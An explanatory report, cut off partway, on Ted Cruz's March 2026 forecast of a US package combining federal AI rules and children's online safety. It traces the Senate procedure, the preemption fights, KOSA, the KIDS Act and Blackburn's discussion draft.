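# Ted Cruz's March 2026 forecast of an AI and children's online safety package, and what followed

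## What Cruz said in March 2026, and the steps a package must pass to become law

Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chairs the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which has wide authority over technology legislation. In March 2026 he said that a legislative package on artificial intelligence and children's online safety could come within six weeks. It is unclear on what occasion he said this.

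A package is a group of bills that lawmakers negotiate and move together, either by merging them into one text or voting on them in one sitting. The two halves of this package had mostly different backers. The White House and many Republicans in Congress wanted one national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Parents' groups and a bipartisan set of senators wanted new obligations on the social media platforms and chatbots that children use. On 20 March the White House sent Congress its AI recommendations, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that day that the administration was trying to pair the two causes. The newsletter also called any such package "a tough lift" because the House and Senate disagreed about the details of the children's bills.

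### How much the forecast claimed

Six weeks from 1 March is 12 April, and six weeks from 31 March is 12 May. Anything that arrived by 12 April was therefore on time, and anything that arrived after 12 May was late. Whether something that arrived in between was on time depends on the day Cruz spoke, which nobody has established.

Cruz's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said "could." If nothing had appeared by mid-May, he might fairly have replied that a package had been possible. A more useful question is what did arrive, and how close to mid-May.

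The plausible readings of "come" are published text, formal introduction and a committee vote. Cruz could publish a draft at any time. Formal introduction requires a sponsor and a day when the Senate is in session. A committee vote is harder, because a majority of the members present has to support some version of the text. Passage by the full Senate is harder still, and a signed law within six weeks would have been extraordinary. Even the administration's optimists were not predicting one that soon. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said on 26 March that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI bill within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). Two days earlier, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a conference that he hoped to "get something done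 this year", as Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step in national AI* (2026) reported.

"Package" is also imprecise. Strictly, it would mean several bills that include both general AI rules and protections for children, but a looser definition might also cover a single bill on children's use of AI chatbots, since that touches both subjects.

### Why Cruz's forecast carried weight

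Unlike most senators who predict a bill, Cruz controlled the relevant committee's calendar. The chairman of a Senate committee decides which bills it takes up, when, and often in which version, and a bill he leaves off the agenda usually does not advance. When Cruz later endorsed one of the main children's bills, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that his support was significant because his committee typically vets and approves such legislation before the full Senate votes.

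Two episodes from that summer show how much this power rests with Cruz personally. In July, when asked about a bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had not yet introduced, Cruz answered that "it's my intention to mark it up". NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, relayed the remark to its members because so much depended on it. Shortly before the committee voted in August, Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz's Hands Now*, drawing on a Politico report, reported that some committee members had not heard from Cruz what he would bring before them.

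His committee also receives more AI bills than any other in the Senate. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, put its share at about 37 percent of all Senate AI bills in the current Congress, compared with 16 and 9 percent for the next two committees. Kraus thought Cruz might be the most influential senator on AI, partly because he had steered the Take It Down Act through Congress. The act deals with intimate images published without consent, including sexually explicit deepfakes, and Kraus counted it as the only major AI bill Congress had passed since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

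The 37 percent figure also means that well over half of the Senate's AI bills go to other committees. A package that drew on those bills would need either the cooperation of those committees' chairmen or a way to bypass them.

Cruz appears to have wanted a package mainly for its AI half. His published AI framework is mostly about removing rules. It would streamline permits for data centres, resist foreign regulation of American companies and prevent "burdensome" state AI laws. Its first piece, the SANDBOX Act of September 2025, would let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations for up to two years at a time, renewable to a total of ten. The framework contains little about children. Kraus found a call to extend the principles of the Take It Down Act to protect schoolchildren, but thought its practical meaning unclear. When the White House recommendations came out in March, Cruz's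 committee spokesperson told Axios that the committee looked forward to advancing AI legislation with priorities like those in the Cruz framework.

The children's half was where the votes were. Kratsios said openly at an Axios event in late March that "we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it", as Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take' on state AI* reported. (Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law, of which more below.)

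### From draft to law

A proposal can circulate for months before a lawmaker introduces it as a bill. The White House document of 20 March listed recommendations but contained no statutory language. Blackburn had a discussion draft, which is bill text that a lawmaker releases for comment without introducing it. Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told reporters that Congress still had to turn the recommendations into legislative text, "where the devil is in the details", and that no one would know what was possible until it did.

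**Introduction.** A senator files the bill, it receives a number, and the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject. This step is easy, but many bills never get past it. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blackburn sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, was at this stage in March 2026. Route Fifty described it as a standalone bill awaiting a vote in Cruz's committee.

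**Markup.** At a markup, the committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. Members can offer small changes or a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text. Substitutes are common because the main negotiating tends to happen in the days before the meeting. As a result, a bill can leave committee looking quite different from the version that went in. Members may approve it by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each one voted. The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote in August 2026, with a Blackburn substitute, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

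**The Senate floor.** The chairman does not control this step. The majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, decides which bills get floor time. The Senate ordinarily passes a bill in one of two ways.

The quick way is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks that a bill pass and it does unless someone objects. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, tried this with two bills on AI in elections before the August recess in 2024. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, blocked both by objecting, calling one "overly broad" and the other a restriction on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Congress has limited time to keep its word on tech legislation* (2024).

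The slow way requires 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, after which a simple majority can pass the bill. The 2024 elections left Republicans with 53 seats, so even a bill that every Republican supports needs seven more votes. Senators must wait a day between filing the motion to end debate and voting on it, and can then debate for up to 30 more hours. An opponent can force the Senate to go through this process twice, once on whether to take up the bill and again on the bill itself.

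Lawmakers can avoid a standalone vote by putting a measure in a larger bill. Budget reconciliation bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement, though Senate rules restrict them to provisions that affect spending or revenue. Cruz's 2025 proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was part of a reconciliation bill until senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *March 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lawmakers can also attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts every year, such as the defence authorisation bill. A senator who dislikes the measure then has to decide whether to vote against the whole defence bill.

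A package works similarly, since a popular measure helps a less popular one pass. But it can also attract opponents. Samp doubted that an omnibus children's bill would succeed, because "everyone starts piling on", and thought a moratorium on state AI laws would make passage even harder.

**Agreement with the House.** Both chambers must pass identical text. One can accept the other's bill, they can exchange amendments, or they can appoint negotiators to write a compromise that both then vote on. Passing two different bills with the same name and general purpose isn't enough. Differences between the chambers' texts were already a problem in March. On 5 March the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the KIDS Act, a package of children's online safety bills with its own version of KOSA, after talks between the parties broke down. At the end of June, Roll Call's *Kids online safety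 push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) still described rival texts that differed over platforms' obligations to their young users. COPPA 2.0, a bill to extend the 1998 children's online privacy law to teenagers, had passed the full Senate in March but still needed to pass the House.

**Signature.** The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. This looked like the smallest obstacle because the package was built partly to the White House's specifications.

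A bill must complete all of these steps within one Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it must start again from the first step. An earlier version of KOSA lapsed this way after passing the Senate in 2024.

The practical deadline was earlier, because most legislating in an election year is finished by August, according to a news analysis reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Democrats would have to supply some of the 60 votes, and the analysis said they had a reason to wait if they expected to win the House in November, since they could improve the deal the following year. Lieu, a California Democrat helping to draft his party's AI plans, thought they should wait.

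### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all, even where a company could obey both sets of rules. Both are called preemption. For example, if Ohio required chatbots to remind users under 18 every hour that they are talking to a machine, and Congress then barred states from regulating chatbot reminders, Ohio's rule would become unenforceable.

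Congress can block state laws without replacing them. A moratorium, a fixed period in which states are barred from enforcing their own AI laws or penalized for doing so, can leave a subject with no specific state or federal rule. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had voted against the 2025 moratorium, spoke more warmly of the White House's new plan. He said that calling on Congress to set a federal standard was "a very different thing" from just saying no to state laws.

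If there is a federal standard, its effect on state laws depends on whether states may exceed it. In the same example, suppose Congress requires a reminder every three hours. If the federal rule is a floor, Ohio can keep its hourly reminder because that rule is stricter. If it is a ceiling, Ohio can't enforce its rule, and children there get a reminder every three hours, like children in other states.

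Companies generally prefer ceilings, which give them one rule to follow. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, argued that start-ups could not survive under 50 different frameworks. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who works on children's online safety in the House, told The Daily Signal that she would "prefer to see a floor rather than a ceiling" because states respond to parents faster than Washington does. Blackburn's discussion draft set a floor for children's protections. It generally overrode state law but left in place any state rule that "provides greater protection to minors".

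A senator who says only that he supports or opposes preemption has not said much about his position, because the exceptions matter as much as the principle.

### The duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to users. For example, a video app's staff might discover that autoplay keeps 13-year-olds watching until two in the morning and that the heaviest users show signs of depression. Even if no law mentioned autoplay, the company would have to take reasonable steps, such as turning it off at night for minors, or it could face legal action.

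The Senate's KOSA contains such a duty. It would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features that contribute to harms to minors, and Rozen lists eating disorders, depression and sexual harassment among the harms named in the bill. The alternative is to set specific requirements, such as that every app must offer parents a time limit. A company can easily tell whether it has complied with a rule like that, but it can comply in full and still leave autoplay running if the parents never open the settings.

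This choice divided Republicans. Some wanted to hold platforms liable for harm, while others preferred lighter rules on transparency and parental controls, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*.

The duty of care also matters for preemption, because holding states to a federal standard harms families more when that standard is weak. The House's KIDS Act had no duty of care, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 6 March that Democrats objected to a provision in the bill that they said would limit states' ability to pass stronger protections.

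## How AI regulation and children's online safety became linked, 2024 to February 2026

In 2024 the Senate's work on children's online safety was mostly about social media. AI became part of the debate in 2025, when Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws and was opposed by people who relied on some of those laws to protect children. Blackburn, who did the most to stop him, wanted Congress to pass KOSA before blocking state AI laws.

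### What KOSA would require

In May 2025, Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced the version of the bill that was pending in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) covers social media and similar platforms, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services if minors (anyone under 17) use them or are reasonably likely to. It exempts email, broadband providers, non-profits, schools, libraries and most news sites. An AI chatbot that a teenager talks to alone doesn't clearly fit any of the covered categories, so senators worried about chatbots had reason to write separate bills.

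The duty of care applies to design features, which the bill defines as anything that encourages minors to use a platform more often, for longer or more actively. Its examples include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance. A platform must take reasonable care over such a feature if a reasonable person would agree that the feature contributes to one of these harms and that the platform could have foreseen it:

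- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose them and they relate to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsion
- physical violence, or online harassment serious enough to affect a major part of a minor's life
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
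- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The bill's more specific sections require platforms to let minors limit who can contact them and opt out of personalized recommendations, and to set such protections to the strongest available level by default. Parents can restrict a minor's spending and time on the platform, and change the account settings of a child under 13. The bill does not require platforms to verify anyone's age.

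The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would enforce these provisions. State attorneys general could also sue over the safeguards, disclosure and transparency sections, but not over the duty of care. Nor could they base a claim under their own state's law on a breach of that duty. Enforcement of the duty of care, KOSA's broadest obligation, would therefore depend on the FTC's willingness to bring cases.

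KOSA sets a minimum standard for state laws. The version the Senate Commerce Committee approved in August 2026 still contains the duty of care, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### The 91–3 vote and the free speech objection

On 30 July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass an earlier version of KOSA together with COPPA 2.0. Parents whose children had died by suicide after online bullying had campaigned for the bill (Jalonick and Ortutay, 2024, *Senate passes bill to protect kids online and make tech companies accountable*).

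Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, was a cosponsor. In a floor speech that the committee published as *Today, the Senate Is Beginning to Put Big Tech On Notice*, he said he had helped negotiate changes including an "express preemption provision" to limit lawsuits arising from "a patchwork of state laws". He was already interested in using a children's bill to restrain the states a year before he tried to restrain them on AI.

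Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah were the only three senators to vote no, Axios (2024) reported. Wyden conceded that revisions had made censorship less likely but thought they "remain insufficient", according to the Washington Examiner's *Children online safety bills breeze through Senate in rare bipartisan win*. He also worried that the bill could support lawsuits against services that offer encryption or anonymity. Common Dreams quoted his warning that a future administration could use the bill to press companies to "censor gay, trans, and reproductive health information".

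The First Amendment prevents the government from banning most lawful speech. Wyden worried that KOSA might suppress such speech indirectly. For example, a 15-year-old might watch videos by people recovering from anorexia. Some of those videos might help her and others might make her worse, and a platform with millions of them can't reliably tell which is which. If the FTC can sue over eating disorders, the platform's lawyers may well advise it to stop showing teenagers any of these videos.

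KOSA's supporters reply that the duty is about how companies design their products. A platform doesn't have to stop minors from searching for anything, or from reaching information about preventing the listed harms. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025, they added a clause that bars the government from enforcing the duty based on the viewpoint of users' speech. EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* described this as the key revision.

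This reply works well for autoplay, badges and late-night notifications, which a company can change without considering the content of any video. It works less well for recommendation systems, which the bill also counts as design features, because deciding what to recommend means deciding which speech people see. The viewpoint clause helps if an official objects to one side of an argument, but it is less clear that it helps if the FTC objects to a whole subject, such as dieting. The clause also can't stop a nervous company from removing more than the law requires.

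The package failed in the House, where Republican leaders opposed it, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). This left the states to write many of the rules protecting children online, so in the later fight over AI, anyone who wanted to suspend state laws would have to say what would replace them.

### The 2025 moratorium

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Cruz suggested a pause on state AI laws. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told him that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). On 13 May the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ban. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, described it in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* as a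 ten-year bar on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA on 14 May.

The House passed the ban as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, the ban had to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits what such a bill can contain. A plain ban on state AI laws is hard to describe as a budget measure.

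Cruz's solution was to tie the moratorium to federal broadband funding. The Texas Tribune explained that states could still regulate AI, but those that did would lose access to the funding. The money came through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them.

The amount of money at stake was disputed until the end. Cruz first proposed denying states that regulated AI access to the programme's existing $42 billion, and a revised version put only a new $500 million fund at risk, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Critics thought the revised text still put the older money at risk. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law and AI, considered this the most likely reading, but not a certain one. A critical analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee used Utah, which had $317 million, as an example.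 In that example, the federal agency running the programme could withdraw the money because Utah had broken one of the new conditions, then offer it back with the moratorium attached. If Utah refused, the money could go only to states that had agreed to the moratorium.

On 27 June Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian, the official who advises on whether a provision fits the rules, had decided the moratorium could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported. This made the proposal much weaker, because a state could keep its AI laws by giving up its share of a fairly small fund.

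Reconciliation also made it harder for Cruz to offer a federal law in place of state laws, a problem that got less attention. The Byrd Rule would probably have kept out a new federal duty to protect children, since that isn't a budget measure either. Cruz could still exempt some state laws from the moratorium.

By then the opposition included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Many of them objected on grounds of states' rights, but their most vivid examples involved children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said the moratorium would stop Cruz's own state from enforcing its protections against AI-generated child pornography. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, was suing the maker of an AI chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium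 would give companies "free rein" to sell products that groom children and encourage suicide.

### The compromise with Blackburn, and its collapse

Blackburn had two reasons to oppose the moratorium. She sponsored KOSA, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of performers' voices and is very important to Nashville's music industry. But she also wanted Trump's bill to pass. Axios reported that before the final weekend she privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that would exempt existing state AI laws, civil liability rules and children's online safety laws.

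On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn announced a deal. The moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights to a person's name or likeness, as The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported. Blackburn dropped her plan to strip out the moratorium and said in a statement to Axios that she looked forward to working with Cruz on passing KOSA.

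The exemptions, however, covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock argued in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that this condition probably defeated the exemptions' purpose, because a law written to deal with AI burdens AI companies almost exclusively. A law requiring companion chatbots to direct suicidal teenagers to a crisis line, for example, is plainly a child safety law, but only AI companies would have to change anything to obey it, and they could argue in court that the burden was disproportionate. Arnold and Bullock thought the ELVIS Act would likely fail the test as well.

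A coalition of more than 130 organizations made the same objection. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* collected it along with about two dozen others. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two conservatives with influence among Trump's supporters, also complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal, arguing that the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws and that the new wording merely made this clear. That may be right about an ordinary fraud statute, but a law about chatbots isn't generally applicable, so the exemption does little to protect it.

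Blackburn withdrew on Monday evening, about a day after announcing the deal. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Axios, 2025) and that Congress should leave states free to act until it had passed KOSA and a federal privacy law. Her position left room for overriding state law once federal protections were in place, and the following year's package grew out of much the same idea.

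Blackburn then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery (2025). The amendment also removed the $500 million, as Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) noted. Cruz had led the effort for the moratorium in the Senate. Blackburn negotiated over it briefly before leading its removal, though some later accounts wrongly say that she proposed it.

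The 99–1 result makes the moratorium look more unpopular than it was. Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, and Tillis opposed the whole budget bill. If every Democrat voted to remove the provision, its opponents needed four Republicans. The Texas Tribune had named Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the most ardent Republican opponents. Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment, so the opponents might have won without Blackburn, but the vote would have been close. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily". Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive.

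Steyer also complained that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". If many senators objected mainly because no federal rules would replace the state laws, supporters of preemption might win some of them over with a bill that included federal protections for children.

### Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

Cruz did not take that advice immediately. In September 2025 he published the AI framework described earlier, which has five pillars:

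1. promote innovation and growth, including through the SANDBOX Act and more federal data for training AI
2. protect free speech from government censorship, at home and abroad
3. prevent a patchwork of AI rules
4. stop harmful uses of AI, such as impersonation scams and sexual depictions of children
5. defend human dignity, including by opposing AI-driven eugenics

The third pillar would bring back preemption, but Cruz did not say what federal standard would replace the state laws, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. At two conferences that month, he also promoted a children's online safety proposal of his own, the Kids Off Social Media Act. It would ban social media accounts for children under 13 and stop platforms from using algorithms to promote content to users under 17, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.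 The bill was separate from the AI framework, and he was not yet offering it in exchange for votes on AI.

The SANDBOX Act was the only part of the framework that Cruz had turned into a bill. To get one of its waivers, a company would have to describe the benefits, list the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweighed them. The agency responsible for the regulation would then decide, and if it refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would have the final say, according to Lawfare. If the agency didn't act within 90 days, the waiver would take effect automatically, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group opposed to the bill.

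A company with a waiver would have to report incidents that caused harm, and its customers could still sue for damages. Each year the White House office would ask Congress to amend or repeal rules that the programme had shown to be unnecessary, so temporary waivers could lead to permanent rule changes for everyone.

Public Citizen argued that the bill would let companies test unsafe products on the public. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said it gave them "roving permission" to violate consumer protection and civil rights rules, according to Roll Call's *Cruz ‘sandbox’ plan for AI draws support, detractors*. Cruz replied that a sandbox was "not a free pass" because companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. He is right that contract, negligence and consumer protection law would still apply, and the right to sue is a real safeguard. But a waiver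 would excuse a company from a rule that its competitors must follow. The 90-day deadline also favours the applicant, particularly at an agency with few staff who understand AI.

If Public Citizen is right that companies could seek waivers from any federal regulation affecting an AI product, they might be able to seek one from the FTC's children's privacy rule. That would have made the bill awkward to combine with a children's safety package.

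The SANDBOX Act also leaves state rules alone, and one lobbyist told Roll Call that AI developers were more concerned with those. That autumn, Cruz said he still expected to get a moratorium and was working closely with the White House, though he had no public plan for bringing one to the floor.

### The defence bill and the December executive order

House Republicans tried next. By mid-November 2025 their leaders were considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence authorization bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Unlike a reconciliation bill, the must-pass defence bill could carry ordinary policy as well as spending, but preemption was still politically difficult.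 Fox News reported that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the moratorium controversial and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights". House Republicans soon backed away from the idea.

The senators who had resisted the first moratorium were pleased, but two of them described what they would accept. Hawley agreed that Congress should create one standard and suggested that "we can start by banning chat bots for minors". Blackburn's office said she wanted a federal framework to protect "children, consumers, creators, and conservatives". Johnson doubted that Congress could write a framework he would be comfortable with, so adding children's protections would not win over every Republican sceptic.

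Cruz told Fox News that talks were continuing but that "it is the White House that is driving". A draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked on 20 November, but the White House had apparently paused it, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed an order on 11 December, after Congress again failed to act.

An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the White House relied on lawsuits and federal funding. Its order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of their remaining BEAD broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. BEAD money was again being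 used to pressure states, less than six months after the Senate's vote.

The order also directed two White House advisers to write a legislative recommendation for a national AI framework that would override conflicting state laws. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. Lennett read this exemption as an acknowledgment of lawmakers who would not compromise on protecting children, which seems right. After two failures in Congress, the administration was conceding the point before negotiations began.

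The order's exemption for state child safety laws limits only what the White House could ask Congress to preempt, although news coverage often described the order as sparing those laws. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no such exemption, so the task force could still have sued over a state's chatbot law for children, and the Commerce Department could have put that law on its list.

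In February 2026 the administration wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate to oppose a bill that would have required AI developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. The letter gave state lawmakers a reason to distrust the exemption. In early March, more than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about federal interference with their AI bills.

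## The three main proposals of March 2026

By 20 March Congress had three texts it could have used to build a package, but none was a bill before Cruz's committee. The KIDS Act was a House bill. Blackburn had not introduced her draft, which was nearly 300 pages long. The White House framework was four pages of recommendations.

### The KIDS Act

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 5 March by 28 votes to 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*. The vote followed party lines. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the committee had revamped its children's legislation at least three times and had lost bipartisan support in the process. The Republican majority was so small that the chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, would probably need Democratic votes on the House floor. (He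 got them in June, for a changed version.)

The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), which Guthrie offered and the committee then amended. It stitches together a number of smaller bills in six titles:

- Title I makes pornography sites check their users' ages.
- Title II covers social media. It contains a version of KOSA, limits on messaging and a ban on most market research on minors.
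- Title III lets parents control who can talk to their children in online games.
- Title IV covers AI chatbots.
- Title V orders studies and education campaigns, including a study of chatbots and minors' mental health.
- Title VI deals with enforcement and other general matters.

Some of the provisions are quite strict. A pornography site could not rely on a user's own statement that he is an adult, though it would not have to ask for a government ID. Social media platforms could not offer disappearing messages to anyone they know is under 17, or any direct messages to a child they know is under 13. Parents of teenagers could approve or refuse new contacts before a conversation starts.

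The bill's version of KOSA is weaker than the Senate's in the way its critics said. Platforms must have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; the sale or use of drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling; and financial harm from deception. The Senate's longer list also covers mental health and compulsive use. The bill also provides that nothing in this requirement shall "impose a duty of care", in case a court reads one into the word "reasonable".

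In the earlier example of a video app whose autoplay keeps 13-year-olds awake until two in the morning, the company would not need a policy on lost sleep or depression, because neither is among the four harms. But another section of the bill covers autoplay. It requires platforms to let minors limit features that cause compulsive use, and to make the most protective setting the default. A 13-year-old might therefore find autoplay off when she opens the app, although she could switch it back on. The missing duty of care got most of the attention in March, but for a feature like autoplay, this default could provide much of the same protection.

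The House bill also gives parents more power than the Senate's KOSA, because it lets them change the account settings of any child under 17, not just those under 13.

Nearly all of this depends on whether the company "knows" that a user is a minor. Under the KIDS Act, a company knows if it has actual knowledge or acts in "willful disregard". If a 14-year-old enters a false birth year and then posts every week about eighth-grade homework, the company would probably not be liable unless someone could show it had deliberately ignored the signs. The Senate's KOSA also counts knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", so the FTC could argue that any reasonable person would have realized the user was a minor. Neither version of KOSA requires the company to check users' ages.

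#### Chatbots in the KIDS Act

The chatbot title began as the SAFE BOTs Act, a bill by Erin Houchin, the Indiana Republican. It applies to companies that offer AI chatbots to consumers, but not to a website whose chat function is incidental to its main purpose. When a company knows that a user is under 17:

- its chatbot may not falsely claim to be a licensed professional, such as a therapist
- it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI system, at the first interaction and whenever the minor asks
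- it must give details of a crisis hotline whenever the minor raises suicide
- it must have policies to ensure that the chatbot suggests a break after three hours of continuous conversation
- it must have policies to address sexual material and the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol

At the markup, Houchin described children "forming emotional bonds with AI companions" and mentioned a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversations with a chatbot. Her title would require a chatbot to offer a child his age a hotline number if the child mentioned suicide. It would not stop the child from having a companion chatbot or give the parents any control over it. Houchin said the hotline rule also covered self-harm, but the text of the substitute mentions only suicide and suicidal ideation.

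The rule on sexual material has a larger gap. The bill defines such material as pictures, film and other visual depictions, so a chatbot that typed out a sexual role-play with a 14-year-old would not violate the title. This is a strange omission, since most chatbots communicate mainly in text. The definition was probably written for the pornography sites in Title I and never adapted for chatbots.

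#### What the KIDS Act does to state laws

The bill has no single rule on state laws. It has a separate clause for each subject, and they use two different formulas.

The clauses on games, market research and parental controls for messaging stop states from enforcing any law that "regulates" the subject, even a stricter one that is easy to obey alongside the federal rule. The clauses in the KOSA and chatbot parts override a state law only if it "conflicts" with the federal one.

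Courts decide what counts as a conflict. The clearest case is a state law that makes it impossible to obey both state and federal law. Courts have also found conflicts where a state law obstructs Congress's goals, and a company could challenge a stricter state rule on that ground by arguing that Congress had deliberately struck a balance. The bill doesn't specify which kinds of conflict it covers. A sentence allowing states to give minors greater protection, like the one in the Senate's KOSA, would have settled the question.

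Demand Progress (2026), a progressive advocacy group, complained on the day of the markup that the bill "preempts existing, stronger state safety laws protecting children". This is plainly right for games and messaging, and it might be right for chatbots, depending on the judge.

All of the clauses leave in place state contract, tort and product liability law, criminal statutes, and general consumer protection law. A family could still sue a chatbot company for negligence.

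### Blackburn's discussion draft

Blackburn published her draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March. In the bill's full title, TRUMP stands for *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance*. She told a Commerce Committee hearing that day that the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this", according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*. A White House spokesperson, asked about the proposal, did not address it directly.

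The draft has 17 titles and covers many subjects that have little to do with children, including layoffs, electricity prices and political bias in AI systems. Five of its provisions are the most relevant to this report.

**A duty of care for chatbots.** Every developer of an AI chatbot would have to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent foreseeable harms to users. Unlike KOSA, this duty would protect adults as well as minors and would not be limited to a list of harms. It might therefore cover a retired man who loses his savings on a chatbot's investment advice as well as a teenager who asks about suicide. The FTC would write rules setting minimum safeguards.

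State attorneys general could also sue for damages, which KOSA does not allow them to do over its own duty of care. But the clause that lets them sue refers to violations by a "covered platform", a term the chatbot title never defines. In the KOSA title it means social media and similar services, which may not include chatbots. Someone seems to have copied the clause from KOSA without changing it. A chatbot company's lawyers would surely notice, and the sponsors would have to fix it before introducing the bill.

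**A ban on companion chatbots for minors.** The draft includes Hawley's GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering minors a chatbot designed to simulate friendship or emotional support. Companies that run AI chatbots would have to verify their users' ages, and they would face criminal penalties for letting chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children. Adults would presumably have to prove their ages too, since a company can't identify minors without checking everyone.

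The draft includes the Senate version of **KOSA**, with its duty of care. KOSA does not require platforms to verify ages, so a social network could take a 15-year-old's word for her age. A chatbot company could not, because the GUARD Act requires it to verify ages.

**New ways to sue.** The draft would let the federal government, the states and private individuals sue AI developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to the section-by-section summary from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. This is much like the product liability that applies to cars and ladders. Two years after becoming law, the draft would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

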